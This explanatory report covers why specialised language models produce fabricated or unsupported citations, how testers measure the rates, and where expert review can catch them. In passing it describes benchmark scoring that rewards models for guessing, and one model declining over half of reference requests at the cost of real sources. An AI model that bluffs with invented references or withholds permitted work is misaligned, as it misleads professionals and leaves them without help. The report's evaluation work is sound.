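# Fabricated citations and expert review when specialised language models are released to professionals

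## Fabricated citations, specialised models and expert review: the basic ideas

A specialised language model is one that a developer has trained, fine-tuned or connected to a document collection for use in one profession, such as law, medicine or a branch of science. The term includes commercial products built on a general model. Professionals use these models to find and summarise sources, but they sometimes produce fabricated citations, which refer to sources that do not exist. They also produce unsupported citations, where the source is real but does not support the statement attached to it. Anyone who releases or buys such a model must decide who checks its references and when.

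In June 2025 the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the public prosecutor for England and Wales, cited two court decisions that do not exist in a document opposing an appeal against extradition to Romania. The Law Gazette reported that the CPS used them to show that courts still followed a 2008 House of Lords ruling. Junior counsel copied both into a second document, and nobody noticed that they were fabricated when the court considered whether to let the appeal proceed. This came to light before the full hearing in February 2026, and the judge said that the citations had not affected the outcome. According to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*, the CPS accepted that generative AI may have been the immediate source and said the operative cause was a human failure to verify. The Solicitors Journal's *Tobosaru v Romania* reports that the judge confirmed the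 2008 ruling remains good law. The legal point was therefore correct, and a reader who knew the law well would have found nothing odd in the argument.

### How a model produces a reference

A language model generates text one word or part of a word at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, and the software adds one of the likelier ones and repeats the step. Training adjusts the model until its probabilities match a very large body of existing text. References are among the most regular parts of that text, with names, a year in brackets, a title, a journal, a volume and a page range. A model that has processed millions of them reliably reproduces the pattern, but nothing in the procedure requires that a matching article exist.

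A language model can guess some parts of a reference from the paper's subject. A paper about customer value will probably have "customer" or "value" in its title and appear in a marketing journal. But its volume number is arbitrary, so even someone who had read the whole paper could not work it out. Almost any small number looks plausible, but the model has to have stored the correct one to get it right.

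Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, traces the parts of one invented reference. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, for papers on RFM analysis, a way of ranking customers. It returned a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with a journal, a volume and pages 1 to 10. The article does not exist, though the journal does. Chitturi and Raghunathan are real researchers who published together in 2007 on a different subject, and "RFM and CLV" opens the title of a 2005 paper by other people. The rest of the title and the numbers match no real paper.

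In a longer study, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), Niimi compared 100 computer-science references from the same model with the real records. Accuracy rose steeply with the number of times other work had cited the paper, which Niimi treats as a stand-in for how often its details appeared in the training text. The model began to recall details rather than compose them at around 90 citations, and above roughly 1,200 it reproduced records almost word for word. It got titles and first authors right at the lowest citation counts, but needed about 1,000 citations for co-authors and journal names, and volume and page numbers stayed unreliable even for famous papers. Fame also introduced a different kind of error. For one article with more than 19,000 citations, the model gave the right authors but a title that belongs to no paper, apparently a blend of two similarly named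 articles by the same lead author and some surveys of the topic. The thresholds are approximate because the study covered only 100 references from one model in one field.

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, examined a much larger set of 108,000 references that nine openly available models produced from memory. In every model, the author list was the part most often wrong, which qualifies Niimi's ordering. The two findings are compatible if the first author's name is easy to reproduce and the complete list is hard, and Niimi did score them separately. Asking for a different citation style made no measurable difference to accuracy, which was highest for the first two references in an answer and fell sharply after that.

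### Why training leaves the errors in place

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that some invention follows from statistics alone, whatever the model's design and even if the training text contains no mistakes. The argument concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be derived from a rule, such as a person's birthday. It rests on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose you draw facts at random from a large population, and 20% of your draws are facts that came up exactly once. Then the chance that your next draw is a fact you have never seen is also about 20%.

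A model is calibrated when its probabilities match the world its training text came from, so that what it rates as 30% likely turns up about 30% of the time. About 20% of a calibrated model's output will be claims about facts of this kind that were absent from its training. The model cannot tell the true claims from the false ones, and there are far more false ones, since each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones. Nearly all of that 20% will therefore be wrong.

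Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". For arbitrary facts they proved that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training text, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. For birthdays E is 364, which makes the second term about half a percentage point. With a billion training examples, the third term is about the same size. If s is 20% and the model is well calibrated, its error rate is at least about 19%.

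This lower bound applies to a model that keeps answering. A model that declines to answer can avoid it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that uses a fixed table of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated in their sense, so δ is large and the bound does not constrain its error rate.

The bound probably does not explain invented references in particular. Kalai and Vempala themselves pointed out that a published article normally turns up many times, in indexes, on its authors' web pages and in other papers, so few references other than very recent ones appear only once. They suggest limited capacity as another possible cause, because a model has to store a great deal besides bibliographies. Niimi's results fit that explanation better, since references to papers with dozens of citations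 still contained wrong details. This is mildly good news for buyers, because a different design, or a database that the model can consult, may fix a shortage of storage, whereas there will always be facts that appear only once.

Developers follow the first stage of training with a second, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models works against this goal. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average and a blank is worth zero, so tuning a model for high scores favours guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining to answer.

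They propose stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. A model with a 30% chance of giving the right volume number would average 0.3 − 0.7 × 9, or −6 points, by answering, so it would do better to leave the answer blank.

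The arithmetic is sound, but Kalai and colleagues only infer from incentives that scoring keeps real models guessing. They do not train a model under the other rule to see whether it invents less. Niimi's experiment is at least consistent with the idea. Niimi instructed GPT-4.1 to leave any doubtful field empty, and 68 of the 100 references still described a real paper with some details wrong.

### Three ways to specialise a model

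The first way is further training, often called fine-tuning, in which the developer continues to train the model on the profession's own texts. This teaches vocabulary and format. It can also teach the model to decline to answer more often, and it improves recall of sources that the new texts mention repeatedly. It cannot supply anything published afterwards, and the model may still get the arbitrary details of rarely mentioned sources wrong. Further training can also make a model less reliable. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on new facts first lowered the rate of invention and later raised it. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning generally recalled references less well than their ordinary counterparts. Fine-tuning improves the professional style even if the facts are no more accurate, which makes a fabricated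 citation harder to spot.

Retrieval means searching a document collection and giving the results to the model before it answers. This addresses the main cause of fabricated citations, because the model can copy a reference from the retrieved text. But the search may miss the right source or return a similar one, and the model may still fill gaps from memory. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three leading models web search and asked for the reference details of 931 named papers. Only about half of the entries were entirely correct, and accuracy was far lower for recent papers than for famous ones, which they take as a sign that the models still relied on memory. Most of the errors were missing or slightly wrong details, and outright invention was rare. Retrieval also doesn't stop a model from citing a real source for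 a claim that the source does not support.

A developer can also leave the general model unchanged and build software around it that controls its inputs and outputs. Rao and Callison-Burch tried a modest version. After the model drafted an entry, a separate program fetched the official record from a bibliographic database, and the model revised the draft against it. The share of fully correct entries rose from 51% to 78%. When the model searched and revised in a single pass, the gain was smaller and the model introduced errors into more details that had been correct. A stricter version could refuse to display any reference it cannot find in a database. This would remove fabricated citations but also block genuine sources that the database lacks.

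A lookup cannot establish that a judgment or a clinical trial supports the sentence that cites it. Someone has to read the source, or the product has to use an AI judge, a model that grades another model's output against written criteria. Products often combine all three methods, so a buyer who hears that a system is "trained on case law" or "connected to the literature" still needs to ask which errors the rest of the design addresses.

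### Types of citation error

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, identified more than 1,000 court filings containing fabricated citations and listed five types of error based on failures in real filings. All five are errors in what the writer included. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, describe an answer that fails because of what it leaves out, which adds a sixth type. In the table, the wrong page and the altered quotation are changes that Liu and colleagues made to genuine briefs to test checking tools. The omission is a constructed example, and the other three examples come from court filings.

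| Error | Example | What to call it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent source | A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". There is no such case. | Fabricated citation |
| Name and reference from different sources | A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. | Metadata error, if the named case exists |
| Wrong page | A citation to page 514 of a decision became a citation to page 511. | Metadata error |
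| Altered quotation | "Falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions", still in quotation marks. | Unsupported citation |
| Misrepresented content | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* on the need to prove the precise content of a defamatory statement. The decision does not address the point. | Unsupported citation |
| Omission | A person who lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The answer says yes and cites a real 30-day rule, leaving out the provision that gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. | Unsupported citation, for this person's case |

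A metadata error is a wrong author, year, page or identifier in a reference to a real source. The second row could be a metadata error or a fabrication. If the named case exists, the error is in the metadata, because a reader can still find the case by name. If only the number is real, the citation is fabricated. One citation can contain several of these errors.

Errors lower in the table take more work to check. A database search exposes most of the errors in the first two rows. Checking a page number or quotation requires the full text, and checking the last two rows requires someone who understands it. The errors rank differently by harm. A page number that is off by three wastes a few minutes. The person in the last row, told on day 40 that the limit was 30 days, would wrongly conclude that it was too late to appeal.

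For that reason, Taranukhin and Shwartz want evaluators to examine every claim that could change what a user does, and to check more than whether its source exists. The source must be current, apply in the right jurisdiction and support the claim as stated. It must also have the authority that the answer implies, so a dissenting opinion must not be presented as binding law. Similarly, in medicine, a model can cite a real trial for a benefit that the trial did not find, or give a guideline's recommended dose but omit its exception for patients with kidney disease.

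Human writers make such mistakes too. Liu and colleagues came across more than ten citation errors in briefs that predate these tools, so a wrong page number is weak evidence that anyone used AI.

### Three places for an expert

Suppose a hospital is trying out a model that answers questions about drugs and gives references. Experts could check its work at three stages, and "expert-reviewed" might describe a check at any of them.

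A release gate is a rule that a model can't be released more widely until experts have reviewed a sample of its outputs and the sample has met a set standard. For example, a panel of pharmacists might grade several hundred answers before the model is used beyond one ward. This shows the panel how often the model makes mistakes and what kinds it makes. A gate can therefore stop the wider release of a bad model, but the panel doesn't see later answers, so it can't catch individual mistakes a model makes after passing.

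Output approval requires an expert to approve each output before it reaches the person who will act on it. In a hospital, for example, a pharmacist would read every answer before the ward doctor saw it. This can stop individual errors, but it takes up expert time on every question for as long as the hospital uses the model. It is also vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions with too little scrutiny. A pharmacist who has approved two hundred sound answers may not open the source for the next one.

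The user's own check is verification by the professional who uses the output, with no other reviewer in between. For example, a doctor opens the cited guideline and reads it. By the CPS's own account, this check failed in the extradition case. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that invented references in scientific papers are mostly scattered thinly among genuine ones, so checking a few references and trusting the rest is a poor substitute.

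An organisation's rules do not guarantee that users will check a model's output reliably. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had AI policies, compulsory AI training and a separate citation review procedure when it filed a bankruptcy motion containing invented material in April 2026. A rival firm found the errors. In a letter to the court, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026), Sullivan & Cromwell admitted that its staff had not followed the policies and that the citation review had missed the errors.

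Evidence about one of these arrangements does not carry over to another. A panel's accuracy when it has time and open sources gives the hospital little evidence of what a busy doctor will notice at two in the morning. We can compare the arrangements by their recall and precision, which apply equally to people and software. Recall is the share of real errors that a check finds, and precision is the share of its warnings that are correct. If a batch of answers contains ten errors, and a reviewer raises twelve warnings of which eight are correct, recall is 80% and precision is 67%. Both figures are needed, because a reviewer who flagged every answer would reach 100% recall without helping anyone tell the good answers from the bad.

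## Measuring how often a model invents references

To find out how often a model invents references, a tester asks it for a large number of them and looks each one up. Published rates run from about 1% to 98%, but both the models and the tests differ a great deal. A buyer who compares two figures needs to know what each tester asked for, where they looked for the references and what they divided by.

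### Running a test

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models that eight developers released between March 2023 and May 2026. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published biomedical papers and asked the models for the missing reference's title, authors, journal, year and identifier. The identifier could be a DOI, the permanent code a publisher registers for an article, or the article's number in PubMed, a large index of biomedical research.

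In 50 of the passages, the missing reference was a fabrication that had been published. Topaz and colleagues tested whether the same text would lead a model to invent a reference again. When a model did, it generally made up a different one, so a list of known fabrications would catch very few. These passages may have made the test harder than ordinary use, because there may be no real paper that supports a sentence that originally cited a fake one.

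Test prompts should resemble users' questions, because wording and topic both change the result. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, generated 36 academic documents with four systems and found more invalid references when the prompt set stricter citation requirements. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields. Every model invented more references when asked for recent work than for foundational work. Naser also cites an experiment in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, but 28 to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. A hospital that tests a model only on common diseases could badly underestimate its errors on rare ones.

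A model can answer the same question differently each time, so Topaz and colleagues ran the passages repeatedly, in two wordings, and got 24,518 usable responses. Software then searched PubMed and the broader research catalogues Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for every title the model gave. It picked out titles that were at least 90% similar, ignoring capitals and punctuation. A person reviewed each match, because two different papers can have almost the same title.

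A single index will miss real sources. In this test, OpenAlex found 548 real works from outside biomedicine. In law, Liu and colleagues found that CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, lacked about 10% of the citations in a set of American appellate briefs from before 2022. This gave them good reason to check the models' citations in Westlaw, a subscription service, as well.

References without a match also need a second check. Naser used a model with web search to recheck 75 references that the checking software had classified as invented, and found that 8 were real. If the same share of all references classified as invented were real, a measured rate of 30% would mean a true rate of about 27%.

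Topaz and colleagues sorted the responses into four categories:

- **Verifiable:** the title belongs to a real paper, and at least one identifier leads to that paper.
- **Partial match:** the title belongs to a real paper, but no identifier leads to it. One model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.
- **Fabricated:** the title matches nothing in the four indexes.
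- **Declined:** the model would not supply a reference.

In this report, a partial match is a metadata error. Some references counted as fabricated may be real papers that the indexes lack or whose titles the model heavily reworded.

The last step is to estimate how much chance could have affected the result. Topaz and colleagues put the overall fabrication rate at 55.4%, with a 95% interval from 50.2% to 60.5%. The interval is wide for so many responses because they came from only 69 passages, and responses to the same passage tend to be right or wrong together. To allow for this, the researchers drew 69 passages at random, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculated the rate. They did this 10,000 times and reported the range of the middle 95% of results. Treating every response as independent would have given an interval of 54.8% to 56.0%, which is far too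 narrow. A tester with limited time therefore learns more from new questions than from repeating old ones.

### How 26 models did without web search

Of the responses, 55.4% were fabricated, 30.9% were verifiable, 12.0% were partial matches and 1.7% were refusals. These figures combine leading models with small and old ones. Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, fabricated references 98.4% of the time and never produced a verifiable one. The five models first released in 2026 had a fabrication rate of 35.3% (interval 29.2% to 41.8%).

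When a developer offered several sizes of model, the smallest produced the fewest verifiable references. Only 2.2% of the references from Meta's Llama 4 Scout could be verified, compared with 36.5% from the larger Llama 4 Maverick. A buyer should therefore ask which size of model a product runs on, since a supplier can cut costs by choosing a small one. Whether a model's weights were public was a poor guide to how often it fabricated references. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, did so less often than ten of the fifteen proprietary models.

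Models were much better at naming a real paper than at describing it correctly. Among the verifiable references, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. Typically the model gave the correct first author and invented the others, which fits the findings by Niimi and by Chen and colleagues. The scoring was fairly strict because every listed name had to match in the right order, although a model could shorten the list with "et al." Three leading models show how large the gap between naming and describing a paper can be.

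| Model | Real paper with a working identifier, share of all responses | Authors correct, share of those papers | Every field correct, share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |

These models would score the same on a test that checked only whether the paper exists. They are also nearly equal for a doctor who wants to open the source, because the identifier leads to it. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 is much worse for a scientist who pastes the reference into a manuscript, and no model tested got every field right in more than 54.6% of its responses.

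All 26 models ran with web search switched off, so the figures show what models can reproduce from memory. They don't predict the error rate of a product that retrieves its references from a database, though they still matter when that product's search finds nothing.

### Declined answers and other denominators

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate in the test, at 10.2% of all responses. But 52.1% of its responses contained a statement that it could not supply reliable details instead of a reference. Out of 1,000 requests, it would give 479 references and invent 102 of them, or 21.3%.

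Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated a reference in 13.0% of all responses and declined to give one in fewer than 3%, so at most about 13.4% of the references it gave were fabricated. Its fabrication rate is higher than Opus 4.8's as a share of all responses, but lower as a share of answers. A hospital can use the share of all responses to estimate how many fabrications to expect from a given number of questions, while a doctor deciding how far to trust a reference already on the screen needs the share of answers.

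Neither figure accounts for the real references lost when a model declines. Per 1,000 requests, Opus 4.8 produced 28 fewer fabrications than Sonnet 4.5 and at least 460 fewer references to real papers. That trade makes sense only where a fabrication does many times more harm than a missing reference, as it might in a court filing that nobody else will check. The difference of 28 fabrications is also uncertain, since the interval for Opus 4.8 runs from 6.3% to 14.4%. When a supplier quotes a low fabrication rate, the buyer should also ask what share of requests the model declined.

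The number of references per answer also matters. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared four pairs of openly available models from 2025 and 2026 on research-level mathematics, without internet access. The newer models cited far more sources. They also invented more references per answer in all four pairs, and several times as many in three, even where the share of citations that were invented did not rise. *ResearchMath-14K* suggests, but did not test, that this happens because developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find, and the models keep producing citations when the tools are missing. If so, a product's fabrications could jump when its search service goes down, so testers should also try the product with search switched off.

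### Whether newer models invent less

Liu and colleagues tested eight versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which was once the default for free users. They worked backwards from real court filings that contained AI-generated fabrications to 92 prompts that could have produced them. One prompt is a request for an objection to a judge's recommendation that the plaintiff pay court fees, and it includes the plaintiff's income, debts and family circumstances. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations in all.

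The GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with the early GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The difference between GPT-5.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Some of the citations counted as invented are metadata errors that attach the wrong case name to a real reference. The prompts also come from filings that had already gone wrong once, so models might invent fewer citations on ordinary legal tasks.

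Citing more obscure cases can't by itself explain why GPT-5.1 invented references more often than the GPT-4o models. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 later citations each, and newer models cite more obscure ones. But the GPT-4o models cited the widest range of cases, with a median as low as 105 later citations, and also had the lowest invention rates.

Among smaller models too, some newer versions invent fewer references than their predecessors and others invent more. In Naser's test, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini invented 11.4% of its references, against 45.3% for the earlier GPT-4o-mini. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 56.8%, up from 48.8% for Haiku 3.5. An organisation that has tested one version of a model should test the next one before switching, even if the new version scores higher on everything else.

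A product's settings can also change the result. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, gave GPT-5.5 the titles and abstracts of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each, without search. They ran the test at a low and a high reasoning setting. With the higher setting, the share of references that matched a real record rose from 78.3% to 84.8%, and the share with no acceptable match fell from 12.4% to 6.8%. The rest were possible matches. A supplier that lowers the reasoning setting to save money may make the references worse without changing the model's name.

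For models released in the second half of 2026, the nearest published measurement covers factual errors in general. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes a test in which an AI judge with web access looked for mistakes in answers to difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The error rate was roughly 60% lower for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant, and more than 60% lower for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. An invented case would presumably count as an error, but so would a wrong date or dose, so the test doesn't isolate invented citations. The history of GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 is a reason not to assume that citations improve as fast as everything else.

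### Models with web search

Models with web search still invent references. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses that ten search-connected systems cited when answering 100 research questions. Two of the ten were research agents, which search and read in many steps before writing a long report.

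The researchers' software requested each web address and, if the request failed, looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. A saved copy meant that the address had once worked, and if there was none, the researchers treated the address as one that had probably never existed. By this measure, the ten systems had invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of their addresses.

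| System | Addresses | Probably never existed | Dead, but once real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Google's research agent, on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Dead links can help show whether a system copies addresses from search results or makes them up. A search engine's index always contains some pages that no longer exist, so a system that copies from it should cite a few of them. GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models cited none, since every dead address they gave lacked a saved copy. This suggests that they composed at least some addresses themselves, but Rao and colleagues could not confirm it because they had no access to the systems' internal design.

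Together, the two agents invented 10.7% of the addresses they cited, and the eight simpler systems invented 4.8%. Almost all of that difference comes from Google's agent, since OpenAI's did better than most of the simpler systems. Google's agent cited about 113 addresses per question and invented 13.3% of them, or around 15 per report, compared with one or two per report for OpenAI's agent.

The rates that Rao and colleagues report could be too high or too low, although they describe the rates as lower bounds. Because the archive is incomplete, they count a real page as invented if it has died and nobody saved it. Some websites return an ordinary-looking page for any address, so an invented one can pass as live. An address can also work but lead to the wrong document.

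The same team put questions from 32 fields to three newer models, this time reporting invented and expired links together as dead links. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, so an average across fields would have understated the rate for a hospital. When the researchers gave the models a small program to test their own links, fewer than 1% of the links in the final answers were dead.

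*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with and without search in long conversations about legal cases, medical guidelines, research questions and code. Search cut the failure rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60% to about 30%, and that of GPT-5.2 from about 54% to 38%. These rates are high partly because they include real sources that don't support the answer, as well as sources that don't exist, and partly because Fan and colleagues chose hard questions.

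A tester can also ask about sources that do not exist. *MuninAI* (2026) reports such a test of a research system that searches a group's own document collection. The developers wrote 80 requests with invented DOIs and 20 with descriptions of invented papers, and left web search on. With each of three underlying models, the system produced no fabricated citation to its own collection. This is encouraging for products that cite only from a fixed collection, although the developers were testing their own system and used 100 items. This kind of test also suits a law firm or hospital that lacks the time to verify thousands of references, because the tester already knows that every source in the questions is fake.

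### From one citation to a whole document

A single invented case in a legal filing can be enough to bring a sanction, so the risk per document matters. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations. If errors are independent, a document with 20 citations has about a 74% chance of containing at least one invented case (1 − (1 − 0.0657)^20), and a document with 40 citations has a 93% chance. Even at the lowest rate in the study, 1.23%, the chance for a document with 20 citations is 22%.

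Errors in one document probably aren't independent, because its citations share a topic, and if the model knows little about that topic, all of them are at risk. The GPT-5.5 experiment by Mobini and colleagues shows this. At the lower reasoning setting, an average of 78.3% of the references in each list of 20 matched a real record. If every reference had the same independent chance of matching, about a third of the lists would have had 17 or more matches. At least half did, and a minority of much worse lists pulled the average down. Average match rates by field ran from 53% to 86%.

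Invented references also cluster in some published papers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 invented references in 14 papers on computing education, seven of them in one paper. Topaz and colleagues mention a surgical paper in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that such extreme cases are exceptions.

Clustering can greatly change the share of documents that contain an invented citation. Suppose nine documents in ten deal with familiar law, where the model invents 2% of its citations, and the tenth deals with an obscure point, where it invents 47.7%. The average is still 6.57%, so a document with 20 citations contains 1.3 invented ones on average, but only about 40% of documents now contain any. Most of the invented citations are in the documents on obscure points, which contain nine or ten each on average.

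As long as the average rate stays the same, differences of this kind between documents can only lower the 74%, so it is best read as a maximum. A law firm can't work out from the per-citation rate alone how far below 74% the true figure lies. It can find out by having the model draft complete documents and counting how many contain at least one invented case. OpenAI does the equivalent for factual errors, measuring both the share of responses with at least one error and the share of individual claims that are wrong.

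## Testing whether real sources support the answer

Looking up a reference shows only that the source exists. In 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research product from LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. Lexis+ AI cited a case, and the citation leads to a real decision by a different judge. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), the researchers think the search probably matched the word "judge" and the plaintiff's surname, Luther.

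A program that checks links would have passed this citation. Magesh and colleagues say such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

The tester starts by splitting the answer into claims, each small enough to be true or false on its own. Suppose a clinical product writes that a drug lowers the risk of stroke and is safe for patients with kidney disease, and cites one trial for both. The trial may support the first claim but have excluded everyone with kidney disease, in which case a single mark for the whole sentence would hide the lack of support for the second.

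A long answer can contain dozens of claims, many of them minor. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose judging a claim's importance by whether it could change what the user does. This test covers deadlines, doses and exceptions, but excludes background definitions unless the advice depends on them.

The tester then reads the cited source and labels each claim as supported, unsupported or contradicted. Taranukhin and Shwartz use seven finer labels, which correspond roughly to these three as follows.

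| Finer label | What the tester found in the source | Simple label |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | It states the claim, and the conditions it sets are met | Supported |
| Inferential | The claim follows by a stated step, such as applying a definition | Supported |
| Partial | It supports only a narrower claim | Unsupported |
| No address | It is on the topic but silent on the point | Unsupported |
| Out of scope | It concerns another jurisdiction, period or type of case | Unsupported |
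| Contradiction | It refutes the claim | Contradicted |
| Unsettled | Authorities conflict, or none decides the point | Unsupported, if the answer treats the point as settled |

Partial support is easy to miss. In the earlier example of the case against a federal agency, the 30-day rule supports a claim about ordinary civil appeals but not a claim about the appeal in that case.

Reading the cited source is sometimes not enough, and someone also has to check that the law it describes is still in force. When Magesh and colleagues asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI applied a test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It cited another case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes the *Casey* test and has not itself been overturned. A tester who compared the answer only with *Reynolds* could have marked it as supported.

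In computer science, an answer is "grounded" when it follows the documents the search returned, even if they were the wrong documents. Buyers reading suppliers' figures should therefore know that a product could score very well by accurately summarising overruled cases.

Finally, the tester calculates two failure rates. The claim-level rate is the share of claims that fail. The answer-level rate, which is usually much higher, is the share of answers with at least one failed claim.

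### A preregistered test of legal research products

Magesh and colleagues ran the first preregistered test of commercial legal research products, and released it as a preprint in 2024 before its journal publication. Preregistered means that they lodged their questions and plan with an outside registry before running the test, so they couldn't select questions afterwards according to which ones the products got wrong. There were 202 questions:

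- **General legal research (80):** points of doctrine, what a court decided in a given case, and practice questions for the bar exam.
- **Jurisdiction or time (70):** points on which courts disagree or the law has changed.
- **Factual recall (30):** simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.
- **False premise (22):** questions built on a mistake. One asks for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached a solar panel.

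They put the questions to Lexis+ AI and two products from Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searches cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides and articles by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, they used GPT-4 without search and told it to cite cases and not to hedge unless necessary. These instructions made its answers easier to compare with the others, but may also have made it less likely to answer "I don't know".

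Thomson Reuters at first refused three requests for access to the Westlaw product. The first version of the study therefore compared Lexis+ AI only with Ask Practical Law AI, and critics objected that these were different kinds of product, according to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the researchers tested the Westlaw product in late May 2024, at least a month after the others.

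The researchers scored every response by hand, first as correct, incorrect or a refusal. If a response was correct, they also checked whether its citations supported the main statements, failed to support them or were missing. They counted a response as accurate if it was correct and properly cited, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or lacked citations. They called it a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source for something the source does not support. Their hallucination rate therefore includes more than unsupported citations, and the results don't give a separate rate for those because the researchers checked citations only in correct responses.

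Three people scored the responses. A fourth, who had only the written instructions, rescored 48 of them and agreed with the original label 85.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect. That is good agreement for legal questions, but the fourth scorer still gave about one in seven of the rescored responses a different label.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
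|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | 175 words |

GPT-4 had a higher hallucination rate than any of the three products. With 202 questions, the margin of error on a rate of 17% is about 5 percentage points either way, so the gap between the Lexis and Westlaw products is too large to be due to chance.

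Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the table only because it so often failed to give a full answer. Among complete responses, the hallucination rate is about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and close to half for Ask Practical Law AI. When Magesh and colleagues compared only direct answers, neither Westlaw nor Ask Practical Law AI was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

Some of Westlaw's errors are probably due to the length of its answers, since a longer answer has more statements that could be wrong. Longer answers also take lawyers more time to check.

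Magesh and colleagues made the questions hard on purpose, and they say that their error rates are not estimates for everyday use. But errors were almost as frequent on general questions, such as those from the bar exam, as on questions about jurisdiction or time.

### How retrieval went wrong

The three products list the documents their searches returned, so Magesh and colleagues could compare the documents with the answers and work out the likely causes of each error. An error could have more than one cause.

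| Contributing cause, share of hallucinated responses | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread or misused the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

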